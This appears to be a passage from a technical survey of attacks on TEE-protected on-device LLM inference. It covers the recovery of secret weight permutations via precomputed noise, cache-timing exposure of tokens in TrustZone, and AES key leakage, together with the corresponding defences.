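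(*a* + *m*)*W* − *mW* = *aW*

Calculating *mW* from scratch would take the TEE as much work as the multiplication it offloads. The TEE therefore prepares a few noise vectors in advance, stores their products with *W*, and mixes them in random proportions for each request.

Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, showed that this shortcut breaks the disguise. Suppose the TEE has prepared only one noise vector, (1, 2, 3), and multiplies it by a new random number *c* each time. The activations (4, 7, 5) become (4 + *c*, 7 + 2*c*, 5 + 3*c*). Doubling the first number and subtracting the second gives

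2(4 + *c*) − (7 + 2*c*) = 1

whatever *c* is, so the noise never hides this combination. Real systems mix more vectors, but still far fewer than there are activations, so many combinations remain exposed. An attacker who collects enough disguised values can identify them and work out the secret order.

The researchers recovered the secrets of one layer of Llama 3 8B in about six minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. They report that the attack also scales to models with 405 billion weights. A related attack defeats the checks that two other systems, Soter and TSQP, use to detect a GPU that returns false results.

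The attacker needs full control of everything outside the TEE, including the GPU, and a device's owner may well have that control. The attack exploits the mathematics of the disguise and does not use timing. Saini and colleagues assume that the TEE is perfect and has no side channels. They mention earlier attacks on partly protected models that relied on statistics and started from a related public model, but their own attack does not need such a model.

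Using fresh noise for every request would fix the flaw, but the TEE would then have to do the heavy arithmetic itself. TZ-LLM does not need to disguise the weights because it keeps them in secure memory and gives the NPU temporary access to them.

### Cache timing and the weights in TrustZone

The cache attacks on TrustZone by Zhang and colleagues and by Ryan targeted keys, not neural networks. Park and colleagues compared eight attacks on networks, and none recovered weights from TrustZone through cache timing. Such an attack may still exist, but dense arithmetic in the secure world should hide the weights' values from an attacker watching the cache, as it does elsewhere.

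A user's text may be more exposed than the weights. TZ-LLM runs a version of llama.cpp, and an embedding's address still depends on the token when the model runs in the secure world. TrustZone rules out Flush+Reload, so an attacker would need Prime+Probe. Gao and colleagues point out that many rows of the embedding table compete for each cache set, so the attacker would find it much harder to tell tokens apart. None of these papers tested such an attack on TrustZone.

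The key that decrypts the model is a more familiar target. TZ-LLM uses the OpenSSL library to decrypt its weights, and an old, table-based version of OpenSSL's AES code leaked a complete key in the TruSpy experiment. Developers of such systems should therefore use data-oblivious decryption code.
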